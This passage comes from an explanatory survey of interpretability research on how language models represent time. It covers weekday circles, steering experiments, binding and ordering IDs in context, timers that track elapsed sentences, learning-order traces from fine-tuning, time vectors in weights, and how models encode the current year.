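In the plane around the circle, this sensitivity dips at each of the seven days, and the low regions extend outwards like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie where sensitivity is low, so Gupta and colleagues take the higher sensitivity between the days as a sign that the model's activations don't normally lie there. They concede that researchers don't yet know how reliable this sign is.

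The effect is much larger along the curve than in the other directions. For small movements along the curve, Llama is 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them, Mistral 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. For the overall measure, the ratios are 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The staircase is therefore a strong result in Llama and Mistral, but the valleys on Llama's map are shallow.

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether positions between the days could represent the time of day. In sentences that named an hour and a weekday, the hour moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation for Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by about a minute, whereas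 an equally large push along a separate direction from early to late changed it by one to two hours. This convincingly answers the earlier evidence. The model represents the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday circle.

The gap between Monday and Tuesday on the circle might also represent uncertainty, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". If it did, the activation should move from one day towards the other. Instead, it stayed close to the line from the centre to one day and moved inwards. When the two days were equally likely, its distance from the centre was 21% to 27% shorter. This pattern is clear for days that are two or three apart. For neighbouring days, which matter most for this question, the two groups of activations are too close together to separate cleanly.

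### What ordinary text shows

Prompts written for an experiment may not produce any activations that fall in the gaps between days on the circle, so Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. At first the gaps seemed full, because activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart.

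Most of this scatter came from the surrounding text. They replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each one. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, and seven separate clusters appeared. The context mostly shifts the whole circle without rotating it.

However, this test only covers activations at the names of the seven days. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral the word "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. So the gaps aren't completely empty, although "weekend" could be an eighth separate state.

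### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) had reported a smooth response in the same model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, and drew a curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

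Steering along the curve moved the probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. To score this, Wurgaft and colleagues drew a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs were from it. For weekdays the score was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 in a straight line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09 (lower is better).

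The researchers also ran the test in reverse, choosing a smooth path through the output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the original curve more closely than a straight line does (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.75 versus 0.32 for months). This is good evidence that the curve matters for the output, because the search did not require the activations to stay near it.

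The conflict with the staircase arises mostly because the groups intervened at different points in the model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so at layer 28 the calculation is nearly over and the activation at the last token largely determines the probabilities of the answers. A point between Monday and Tuesday then produces a mixture of the two. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with the same questions, moving the weekday in the question at layer 2 gave the staircase, and moving the answer at layer 28 gave the smooth change.

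Both results can therefore be right. Late in the model, a position slightly off a day can represent slight uncertainty about the answer, and Llama puts some probability on neighbouring days when it answers such questions. Early in the model, nobody has found anything that the positions between two days represent. Wurgaft and colleagues list as a limitation that they manipulated only outputs, not the intermediate quantities the model uses to reach an answer. The sum of 14 is one of these quantities, and moving along the late curve can't reveal it.

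### From a shape to an algorithm

GPT-2 also has circles for weekdays and months, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions right, about as many as it would have by guessing. So a model can have the circles without being able to do the calculation.

Intervening on the circle does little to distinguish rotation from addition, because both algorithms begin by identifying the month in the question. A swap into a task where only one of them predicts 14 did distinguish them. Other claims about algorithms need the same kind of test, and choosing one requires at least two candidate algorithms, specified in enough detail to predict different outputs.

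Rotation on the circle of months isn't completely ruled out even in Llama-3.1-8B, because Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how the model converts 14 to February. It could have memorised which month goes with each number, or it could place 14 on a circle with twelve steps, where 14 falls on February. The frequent errors with larger sums fit memorisation better, because a circle would treat 2, 14 and 26 alike.

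## How does a model keep track of order in the text it is reading?

Language models tag the people and things in a text by order of mention, and these tags help determine which fact a model retrieves later. Models also carry information about how long ago a feature of the text, such as its language, changed. However, when researchers altered that information, the models' predictions did not change in any consistent way.

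### Four quantities in one story

Here is a three-sentence story: "Nora closed the café at six. Omar had brought the bread that morning. Priya had cleaned the oven the night before."

| Quantity | Value in the story | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | "Priya" is the 14th word | A longer first sentence |
| Order of mention | Priya is the third person mentioned | Putting her sentence first |
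| Time since an event | By the end, two sentences have passed since the one about Nora | Another sentence at the end |
| Order of occurrence | Priya acted first | Different times, such as "the night after" |

Transformers receive token position directly, because attention takes into account how far apart two tokens are. A model has to work out the other three from the text. (Time-reinstatement heads, which bring back a signal of where a quoted passage first stood, also deal with places in the text, not with what happened when.)

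None of the probing experiments below tests how models track the order in which events happened, so the closest evidence comes from models' answers. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models how pairs of events in a passage relate in time. Accuracy was lower when the passage told the later event first, falling from 0.543 to 0.415 for a DeepSeek model and from 0.450 to 0.214 for a Gemini model. For three of the four models, about three quarters of the wrong answers on these reversed pairs matched the order in which the passage told the events.

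It remains uncertain how much flashbacks by themselves confuse models. The results look as if models fall back on order of mention when they can't work out the chronology, but the effect was no longer significant for any model after controlling for the distance between the two sentences and for which relation was correct. Gemini's errors also depended on a different order, the one in which the events were listed for it.

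### Binding IDs

To answer a question about Omar, a model has to link the bread to him and the oven to Priya. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this problem with short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair a matching tag, called a binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model would then select the country whose tag matches his.

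In their account, the tag is a vector that the model adds to the activation. For the k-th pair in the text,

activation at the name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at the country = g(country) + c(k)

The vectors b(k) and c(k) depend only on k, so the second pair gets the same tags whether it is Bob and Thailand or Carol and Peru.

We can estimate the difference between b(1) and b(2), though we can't observe either one separately. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second name over many texts and subtracted the average at the first name, so that the particular names cancel out. They did the same for the countries. Then they added the country difference to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the activation at "Thailand". If the account is right, this swaps the two countries' tags, and the model should now place Alice in Bangkok.

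The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the original answer, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the strongest evidence that only the match between tags matters. Exchanging both sets of tags changes the activations more than exchanging one set, yet it restores the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

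Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the tag is just the token's position. They changed the position information that attention uses, gradually swapping the two names' positions. The model's answers hardly changed. Once the model has written the tag, it can find the right country without relying on the name's position.

Tags estimated from one kind of text can work in another. In texts with three people, replacing the tags with ones from other tasks, such as one about coloured shapes, gave accuracies of 0.71 to 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the task's own tags and 0.33 for guessing. Tags from a task with longer, biographical attributes worked much less well, at 0.47. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, but they also found one question-answering task for which models use a different mechanism.

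These experiments only require the tags to differ from each other, so arbitrary labels would explain the results as well as "first" and "second" would. Mixtures of tags also worked as tags, and the model confused pairs whose tags lay close together. This hints that the tags are arranged in a more orderly way, but it doesn't show that they follow the order of the text.

### Ordering IDs

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for order in the model's activations. Their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning for example with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with "Box Z contains the". They saved the activation at the box's letter in this last phrase and applied principal component analysis to the activations from 1,000 texts. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the activations lined up along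 the first component by the order in which the boxes were mentioned, regardless of their letters. The analysis uses no labels, so order of mention must be one of the main ways these activations differ.

Dai and colleagues call the signal an ordering ID. To test whether the model uses it, they took the activation x for the first box and moved it along this component:

x_new = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here B projects onto the subspace that holds the order, v is the length of a step, β is the number of steps and α sets the overall strength. In the example text, the objects after the coffee and the stone are the map, coat, string, watch and meat. With one to six steps, the model put these objects in Box Z:

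stone, map, map, string, watch, meat

The answers move through the list, though the model answers "map" twice and skips "coat". Dai and colleagues suggest that this happens because each place in the list takes up a range along the component, so a step of fixed length can stay within a range or jump over one. The formula also makes the steps hard to interpret, because it multiplies whatever part of x already lies in the subspace. A simpler version avoids this by adding the average difference between, say, the fourth box and the first, and it gave similar results.

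Later boxes also stand at later tokens, so Dai and colleagues had to rule out that the component simply holds token position. When they put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, the value along the component was almost unrelated to the length of the filler. This test is only partial evidence because filler at the start shifts all the boxes equally, and a count of tokens since the start of the list would give the same result. In a better control, they repeated an earlier pair several times, so that boxes with different places in the order stood at the same token position. The boxes still lined up by order along the component.

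An object and its box have similar values on the component, but the correlation between these values fell only slightly in texts like "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E", which don't put the apple in the box. So the component mainly encodes order, which the model can then use to match objects with boxes. Dai and colleagues looked only at the question, and they say they can't explain how the model records the order while it reads the list.

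### A question that points to the second fact

In those texts every fact has one box and one object, so the second box is always in the second fact. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, separates the order of the items from the order of the facts and concludes that models count facts. Zhou's texts are lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", followed by a question about one of the people. The experiments examine the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

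The hypothesis is that the activation h for a text C and a question q is roughly a sum of two parts:

h(C, q) = c + a(p)

The part c depends on the text, while a(p) depends only on p, the list position of the fact we ask about. Zhou calls a(p) the fact's address. If we ask about Bob instead of Alice, c stays the same, so the activation changes by a(2) − a(1), whoever the people are. Zhou averages this change over many texts and calls the result the ordinal vector.

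When Bob's sentence comes first, switching the question from Alice to Bob would change the activation in the same direction as before if the activation held the person's name, and the cosine between the two changes would be 1. If the activation holds the order, the change now runs from the second fact to the first, so the cosine should be −1. Zhou measured −0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, −0.82 in Gemma-3-4B and −0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B.

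Zhou separated the order of facts from the order of names by using texts like "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact. In at least 96% of cases, the activation for a question about her was closer to the average for second facts than to the average for third facts.

Zhou then tested whether the address determines the answer. In new texts with four facts, applying the ordinal vector from the first fact to the second should make the model answer a question about the first person with the second person's food. In another test, Zhou replaced the whole activation with one from a different text, whose question was about a fact at another place in the list. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the answer from the intended place.

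| Intervention | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector, in lists | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| Adding the vector, in short paragraphs | 44.5 | 42.4 | 14.0 |
| Replacing the whole activation, in lists | 80.9 | 72.0 | 51.3 |

Random vectors of the same length almost never worked in lists (at most 0.01%). In the third row, the activation swapped in came from a text with other people and other foods. The model still answered with a food from its own text, so the activation mostly carried a position in the list.

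The evidence is convincing for Qwen but less complete for Llama and Gemma. The averages for the four places explain 66% of the relevant variation between questions in Qwen, 49% in Llama and 29% in Gemma. In long lists, models also retrieve facts in other ways, such as through the name itself. Zhou's general claim that language models address facts by order of mention is therefore too strong, though order of mention is clearly one of the things they use.

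Token distance is again a possible confound. When Zhou inserted filler to separate distance from order, Qwen chose the fact at the right place in the order 72 percentage points more often than the fact at the right distance. The gap was smaller in Gemma and Llama.

In lists of up to eight facts, the addresses lie in sequence and get closer together later in the list. The closer an address is to its neighbours, the less reliably the vector reaches it. In Qwen, the vector reached the first fact 82% to 95% of the time, did worse towards the middle and, in most lists, improved slightly at the end. Zhou suggests that this crowding may help explain why models retrieve facts less well from the middle of long texts, though the experiments didn't use long texts.

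The model looks up the address only partway through its layers. In Gemma, the ordinal vector worked 44% of the time in layer 22 and never in layer 23, where an activation copied from another text instead carried over the start of that text's answer 67% of the time. By layer 23, the model has apparently used the address and replaced it with what it found there.

Zhou also looked at ten checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. After 5 billion tokens of training text, the cosine for reversed facts was 0.98, so the activation followed the person. By 42 billion tokens, the cosine had fallen to −0.61, though the model still answered only about half of the questions correctly. Models therefore seem to learn this use of order early, from ordinary next-word prediction.

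If these results carry over to the café story, asking what Priya did would move the activation to the third address. This would help the model find the sentence about the oven, but it would not help the model work out that Priya acted before the others.

### How drift can look like order

A probe for order can succeed trivially, because activations change steadily along any text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured this change in two language models. The later a position came in the text, the more dimensions its activations spread over. A combination of the activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

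Lubana and colleagues raise this as a problem for sparse autoencoders, which treat each token as independent of the others, but it also matters for probes. Suppose one entry of the activation rises by 0.1 with every sentence, for reasons unrelated to the content. If three sentences each state a fact, the entry's values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a probe that multiplies them by 10 gives the order of the facts perfectly. The same probe will work on new texts, so testing it on held-out data doesn't expose the problem.

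One solution is to vary position separately from order, as Dai and colleagues and Zhou did with filler. Another is to fit the drift and subtract it. Zhang and Marin-Llobet, whose experiment on elapsed time comes next, first subtracted each document's average activation. Then, for every entry of the activation, they fitted a curve over the sentence number t,

β₀ + β₁t + β₂t²

and kept only what the curve didn't explain. This removes the steady rise in the example completely. It would also remove much of the real signal in a plain list, where order increases with t just as drift does. The method works for elapsed time because a timer keeps starting again, so its values run 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and hardly correlate with a smooth curve. It doesn't remove every kind of drift, though, since the activations could still become more spread out along the text after their average trend is gone.

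### Two timers in one text

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether a model can keep track of two elapsed times at once. They built 100 documents of 48 short sentences each. The language switches between English and German every three sentences, and the topic switches between house and field every four. Each timer counts the sentences since the last switch:

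| Sentence | Language timer | Topic timer |
|---|---|---|
| The mountain is high. | 2 | 0 |
| Der Fluss ist breit. (The river is wide.) | 0 | 1 |
| Der Stein ist grau. (The stone is grey.) | 1 | 2 |
| Der Wald ist dunkel. (The forest is dark.) | 2 | 3 |
| The chair is heavy. | 0 | 0 |
| The lamp is bright. | 1 | 1 |

Nothing in the text labels the switches. Because three and four have no common factor, every combination of the two timers comes up about equally often, and knowing one timer doesn't help predict the other. When analysing the topic timer, Zhang and Marin-Llobet left out sentences where it was 3, so both timers have three possible values and random guessing is right 33.3% of the time.

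They ran the documents through ten models with roughly one to seven billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. Linear probes read the middle-layer activation at the end of each sentence. Depending on the model, the probes got 84% to 96% of the language timers right and 40% to 53% of the topic timers. The topic timer is readable, but only barely in some models.

A probe could recognise the value 0 just by detecting a change in the current sentence. To rule this out, Zhang and Marin-Llobet also ran a test with only the values 1 and 2, where guessing gives 50%. The probes still scored 89.3% for language and 59.8% for topic.

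**Removing one timer.** For each timer they averaged the activations at each of its three values. Three points lie in a plane, and they deleted this plane from the activations, much as Elazar and colleagues deleted a probe's direction. They then trained a new probe on what was left, using separate documents for finding the plane, training the probe and testing it. These are the average accuracies over the ten models:

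| Timer that the probe reads | Nothing removed | Its own plane removed | The other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

Removing the language plane cut the probe's advantage over guessing by 84% on the language timer but only 2.8% on the topic timer. Removing the topic plane cut it by 57% on the topic timer and 1.6% on the language timer. The same pattern appeared in every model, and it held when the gaps between switches varied at random between three and five sentences. The random gaps are useful because, with regular switches, the time since the last switch also determines the time until the next.

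In real dialogues, the separation was weaker but still clear. One timer counted utterances since the last emotional one, and the other counted utterances since the last one of the most common type. Removing a timer's own plane damaged it about eight times as much as removing the other timer's plane.

**How separate are the planes?** The two planes are partly aligned. The smaller angle between them averages 54°, compared with 80° for unrelated planes in the same space. A probe restricted to the topic plane reads the language timer 16.6 percentage points better than guessing. However, planes built from shuffled labels average about 11 points, and in one of the ten models the shuffled plane did better than the topic plane. This modest overlap in information is compatible with the removal results because the model holds most of its information about the language timer outside the topic plane.

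The two timers also combine almost by simple addition. Zhang and Marin-Llobet averaged the activations for each of the nine combinations of values and fitted

average for (a, b) = m + u(a) + v(b) + remainder

The remainder accounts for 10.1% of the variation between the nine averages. Sampling noise alone would produce about 5.2% if the timers were exactly additive, and shuffling the labels gives about 50%. So moving the language timer from 1 to 2 shifts the activation in nearly the same way at every value of the topic timer.

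The results also hold for longer timers. With 51 values instead of three, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the true timer fell only from 0.91 to 0.86 across four models, and the averages needed about four dimensions instead of two. The separation was slightly weaker, because removing the other timer's subspace lowered this correlation by 4.9% instead of 0.15%.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet moved activations within a timer's plane from the average for one value to the average for another. The probe then read the new value in 94.2% of cases, compared with 6.6% for a random shift of the same length. This is weak evidence that the model uses the timer, because the probe learned to tell these averages apart and should therefore give the moved activations the new label.

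The better test is whether the model's predictions change. Zhang and Marin-Llobet first checked that models pick up the schedule at all. When the language timer is at 2, a switch comes next in documents that switch every three sentences but not in those that switch every four. They compared the probability the models gave to a next sentence in the other language in the two kinds of document. They then subtracted the same comparison at a timer value of 1, when no switch comes next in either. In all ten models, the odds of a switch were roughly 6 to 60 times higher when one was due. A Qwen model with random weights showed the opposite effect.

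The researchers then moved the language timer from 1 to 2 at the end of a sentence, which should make a language switch more likely. On average, this raised the odds of a switch by about 0.5%. Moving the topic timer by the same distance raised them by about 0.9%, although the topic has nothing to do with the language. The language timer had the larger effect in only five of the ten models.

So the models predict the switches, but there is no evidence that they use this plane to do it. However, the test covers only one change of value, at one token and in one layer. The tokens of the next sentence can still attend to all the earlier sentences, whose activations the intervention did not change. If a model recomputes the language schedule from those sentences, altering the timer would have little effect on its predictions.

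### A clock that does affect the output

Diffusion language models offer a contrasting case. They start with a row of placeholders, called masks, and replace some of them with words at every step until none are left. In many such models, nothing tells the network explicitly how far it has got. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, define progress as

τ = 1 − (masks left / length of the answer)

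They trained probes to predict τ from the activation at a single token in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. R² was above 0.5 in every layer of LLaDA, with similar trends in Dream, and τ could be predicted even from tokens that had already been unmasked. The probes were small neural networks, so a linear probe might not do as well. The result is not very surprising, because the masks are in the model's input and attention can roughly count them.

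The intervention is more interesting. For each layer, Rulli and colleagues averaged the activations at 100 levels of progress. To make the model's activations look as if it had got further, they subtracted the average for the current level and added the average for a later one, at every token:

h_new = h − μ(current) + μ(target)

In the late layers, aiming for a later level raised the probability that the models gave to their top choice for each token, and aiming for an earlier level lowered it. Random changes of the same length had no consistent effect. Two dimensions were enough to reproduce the result, and the averages lie along a roughly parabolic curve.

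This is better evidence of an effect on the output than the timer study provides, but the clock may not cause that effect. Near the end of an answer, the model has most of the words as input and usually predicts the rest with higher confidence. The average activations for late steps therefore reflect high confidence as well as a high τ, and adding them in a late layer could raise confidence directly. Rulli and colleagues compared the steered probabilities only in summary and did not examine which words change.

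In the early layers, steering had about as much effect as a random change. When Rulli and colleagues altered the signal in layer 6 of LLaDA, the probes' readings drifted back towards the true level over the following layers, except for extreme targets. The model apparently recomputes its progress several times. If ordinary language models do the same with the time since a switch, a change in the middle layer could fade before it reaches the output, even in a model that relies on the timer.

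## Does a model register when it learned something and what year it is now?

A language model can keep a trace of when it learned about someone, at least when researchers teach it new names in separate stages. Models represent the current year less coherently. The year a model gives when asked and the year at which it switches from "was" to "will" come from different parts of training, and changing one often doesn't change the other.

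### Six lessons in a known order

It is hard to say when a model learned about Cleopatra during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, because her name appears throughout. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, therefore taught a model new names in an order they controlled. They gave each of 16,000 famous people a random string such as "sjdhf" as an alias, so that nothing from the model's earlier training about the person could help. For each alias, they wrote four questions with answers, on subjects such as the person's birth or occupation. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B (continued training the finished model on extra data) on one group after another, with five passes over each.

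They then asked a question that was not in the training data, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and averaged the activations over the aliases in each group. This gave six points, c₁ to c₆. They used the difference c₁ − c₆, averaged over several test questions and two training runs, as an axis. The six points lay along this axis in the exact order of training, close to a straight line.

The axis is built to separate groups 1 and 6, so the evidence comes from the order of the four groups in between. Those four would fall in the right order by chance one time in 24. They fell in the right order in all four training runs, each with its own aliases, including two runs that were not used to build the axis. An axis built from groups 5 and 6 alone also put all the groups in order, but one built from groups 1 and 2 put a few neighbouring groups in the wrong order.

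Individual activations vary widely around the six averages. The plane that shows these averages best contains only about 1% of the variation in the activations. Even so, a linear probe could distinguish group 1 from group 6 with over 90% accuracy on aliases it had not been trained on. Accuracy was about 80% when the aliases were more natural, like "prickly cyan mouse", and the wording of the training examples varied more. Neighbouring groups were harder to distinguish, especially the early ones.

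Unlike many studies of dates, this experiment included a baseline test of the same probe on the model before fine-tuning. The probe scored 50%, no better than guessing, so its later accuracy can't come from the strings themselves. It also scored 50% when the model had learned all six groups mixed together from the start, so the signal depends on the order of training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same effect in three Qwen2.5 models, and in Llama-3.1-8B with a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights (about 85% accuracy). One pass over five times as many examples worked just as well, so the effect doesn't require repeating examples.

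### Recency, or strength of memory?

Perhaps the model has memorized recent aliases better, and the probe detects how strong the memory is. Some results fit this. Aliases the model was never trained on lay at the opposite end of the axis from the most recent ones. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of five moved it further towards the recent end. When the researchers trained on an old group again as a seventh stage, it also moved to the recent end. Sometimes later groups moved with it and their order reversed.

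To test the simpler explanations, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a model with two training stages. They sorted its activations into bins by six statistics at once, such as the length of the vector and its largest entry, and kept equal numbers from both stages in every bin. A probe trained on this matched sample can't rely on later aliases having, say, longer vectors. Matching lowered accuracy more than randomly discarding the same amount of data did, but only at two of the last ten tokens. Matching seven statistics of the model's predictions, including how spread out they were, affected accuracy at the same two tokens. Matching on the variety and uncertainty of sampled continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but the probe remained well above chance.

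So the probe does not depend on any crude measure of confidence. It could still depend on a subtler one, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge, because an axis running from never-seen to seen aliases also puts the six groups in order.

After the six stages, the researchers trained the model for another 30 passes on all the groups shuffled together, which made every group equally recent. The groups' averages moved closer together but kept their original order, and the probe could still distinguish group 1 from group 6 about 63% of the time. "Time since the model last saw the name" therefore doesn't fully describe what the probe detects either. The researchers suggest that the difference persists because it does no harm, so nothing in training removes it.

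The trace also seems to be tied to the alias more than to the individual fact. In one variant, every alias appeared in both stages but with different questions. Probes then identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the two-stage model to answer the question "Which training stage is this alias from?" It got 79.8% right on aliases left out of this training, where guessing would give 50%. The model's later layers can therefore use the signal, but only after training to report it, and nobody has shown that a model uses it unprompted. If one did, it might be able to recognise beliefs that someone had recently inserted by fine-tuning, and the researchers ask whether it could resist them.

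These results may not carry over to pretraining, because developers usually shuffle pretraining data, which makes it more like the mixed condition where the probe failed. However, the lines from separate training runs were roughly parallel, which led Krasheninnikov and colleagues to suspect that the direction existed before those runs began. They suggest using it to recover the order of a model's pretraining data, but they haven't tried this. The largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters.

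### Time vectors in the weights

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, looked for time in a model's weights instead of its activations. They also studied a different kind of time, the date of the training text. They started from T5, an older family of Google models, and fine-tuned a separate copy on text from each year. If θ₀ is the list of all the original weights and θ₂₀₁₅ the list after fine-tuning on 2015, the time vector for 2015 is

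τ₂₀₁₅ = θ₂₀₁₅ − θ₀

Time vectors for nearby years point in more similar directions than those for distant years. When the vectors for two years are more similar, a model trained on one year tends to predict text from the other better. For news, the correlation between this similarity and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was between −0.74 and −0.87, depending on the model's size. Fifty-eight models fine-tuned on single months also showed a seasonal pattern. A model trained on one month's news did slightly better on news from the same month in other years than on news from other months, and the vectors showed the same pattern.

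Nylund and colleagues also averaged the vectors for 2012 and 2016 and tested the resulting model on news from the years between. Its perplexity was 13.77, lower than the 2012 model's 13.92 and the 2016 model's 13.84, but higher than the 13.65 of models trained on the right year. The gain was much larger for guessing the political affiliation behind a text, where the average of the 2015 and 2020 vectors scored 0.78 on the years between, against about 0.69 for either model alone and 0.83 for the right year's model (1 is perfect). The best mix for 2013 contained more of the 2012 vector, and the best mix for 2015 more of the 2016 vector. This is hard to explain unless time matters, although averaging models can also help for unrelated reasons.

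They also tried to update a model to a year for which they had no labelled examples:

τ(task, new year) ≈ α₁τ(task, old year) + α₂τ(text, new year) − α₃τ(text, old year)

The method adds the difference between the vectors for two years of plain text to a model that already does the task. This generally improved performance on later years, but enlarging the old task vector also helped, so the added difference doesn't explain all of the improvement. Averaging the vectors for all years did not produce a model that did well across all of them. On news, the smallest T5 reached a perplexity of 34.70 with the averaged vectors, worse than the best single-year model (34.45) and far worse than one trained on all the years together (29.17).

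News from neighbouring years shares names and topics, so it isn't surprising that models trained on it have similar weights. More importantly, a time vector is the difference between two models' weights, so it doesn't show that any single model can distinguish 2013 from 2015.

In one experiment on the order of learning, Nylund and colleagues trained a small T5 on the months in sequence and compared its accumulated weight change with the vector for each year. After they corrected for an overall decline, similarity to each year's vector peaked just after the model finished training on that year, so the weights also reflect recent training.

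### The year in a model's verbs

A model has no clock, but developers can put the date in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Without that date, the model can rely only on what it learned in training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* measures this in two ways.

The first is the associative year. Given "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and given "In 2040 there", with "will". The associative year is the first year for which

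P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

These five words receive over 90% of the probability on average, so ignoring the rest loses little. The second measure, the declarative year, is the year the model states when asked, averaged over ten prompts.

In 13 base models, which have had only pretraining, the associative year missed the data cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for a method based on the perplexity of dated Wikipedia text. Asking about months as well as years reduced the average error to 0.75 years, although the answer for one model, OLMo2-7B, was five years too late.

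Five of the models have a cutoff in 2020 and the other eight have one in 2023, so guessing 2023 every time would give an average error of only 1.15 years. This makes the figure of 0.85 less impressive. The better evidence is that the associative year separates the two groups. It is 2019 or 2020 for all the models with a 2020 cutoff and between 2021 and 2024 for those with a 2023 cutoff. When it is wrong, it is usually too early.

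The researchers could trace the associative year to the training text. OLMo2 is an open model whose pretraining data anyone can inspect, and it has two stages with different data. They counted how often each year occurs with each tense and applied the same definition to the counts:

| Source of the associative year | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there" plus a verb | 2020 | 2024 |
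| Counts of years and verbs in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |

The models change when the data changes between stages and stay fairly stable within each stage. This fits Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the circle of months.

It also suggests that the models have learned which tense goes with which number, and that this doesn't carry over to other things that depend on the present. The associative year persisted when the wording changed, even when the verb came before the year, but it disappeared when the prompt named an event instead of a year. The OLMo2 models preferred the past tense even after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", although those games took place in 2026 and the models' data ends in 2023. When asked for the most recent holder of a title, base models gave the answer that was current at the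 cutoff for only 4% of prompts and an outdated one for 81%.

### One direction for past and future

Inside OLMo2-7B, a single direction at the year is enough to control the tense. The researchers found it with distributed alignment search. With one dimension, the swap between prompts is simple. If w is a direction of length 1, h the activation in "In 1960, there" and s the activation in "In 2040, there", then

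h_new = h + (w·s − w·h) w

This gives the first activation the second one's value along w and changes nothing else. If w carries what the model needs to choose the tense, the first prompt should now continue with "will". The search found such a direction at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. (OLMo2's tokenizer splits 2002 into "200" and "2", so the last token is the final digit.) Removing the output of attention heads or MLPs suggested that the information takes a similar route. The removal had the most effect at the year in early layers and at the end of the prompt in late layers, much as it does when models recall facts.

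Swapping along a random direction gave the expected tense 14% of the time. Both years call for the same tense in exactly 14% of the test pairs, so the random swap had no effect. In a copy of the model with random weights, the search found no direction that worked, and the success rate was 0%. This control shows that the search doesn't create the effect by itself, but it is easy to pass, because a score below 14% suggests that the random network wasn't predicting "was" or "will" even before the swap.

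It is less clear what the direction represents. The test years ran from 1000 to 4000 and there were only two possible outcomes, so a direction that recorded only "before or after the cutoff" would pass as well as one that recorded the year, and one that recorded only the size of the number might too. When the researchers took the value along w from a number in a sum, such as the 1945 in "7 * 8 + 1945 is", the swap worked every time in layer 4 but in only 35% of cases by layer 20. The early layers therefore seem to treat any four-digit number alike, and the direction becomes more specific to years in later layers. Values from prompts without a number, such as "In summary there", failed completely in most layers and never worked in more than 46% of cases.

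### The year a model states

Base models don't consistently give the same answer for the current year. After pretraining, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts, and it assigned them a probability of only about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses, it answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60%. 2023 is also the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data.

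To find out which part of this step mattered, the researchers repeated it with altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model settled on 2021. Learning to follow instructions is therefore enough to make the answers agree with each other, but not enough to bring them to 2023. When the researchers added a constant to all the four-digit numbers, the declarative year moved with them. With 200 added, the model gave the year as 2223.

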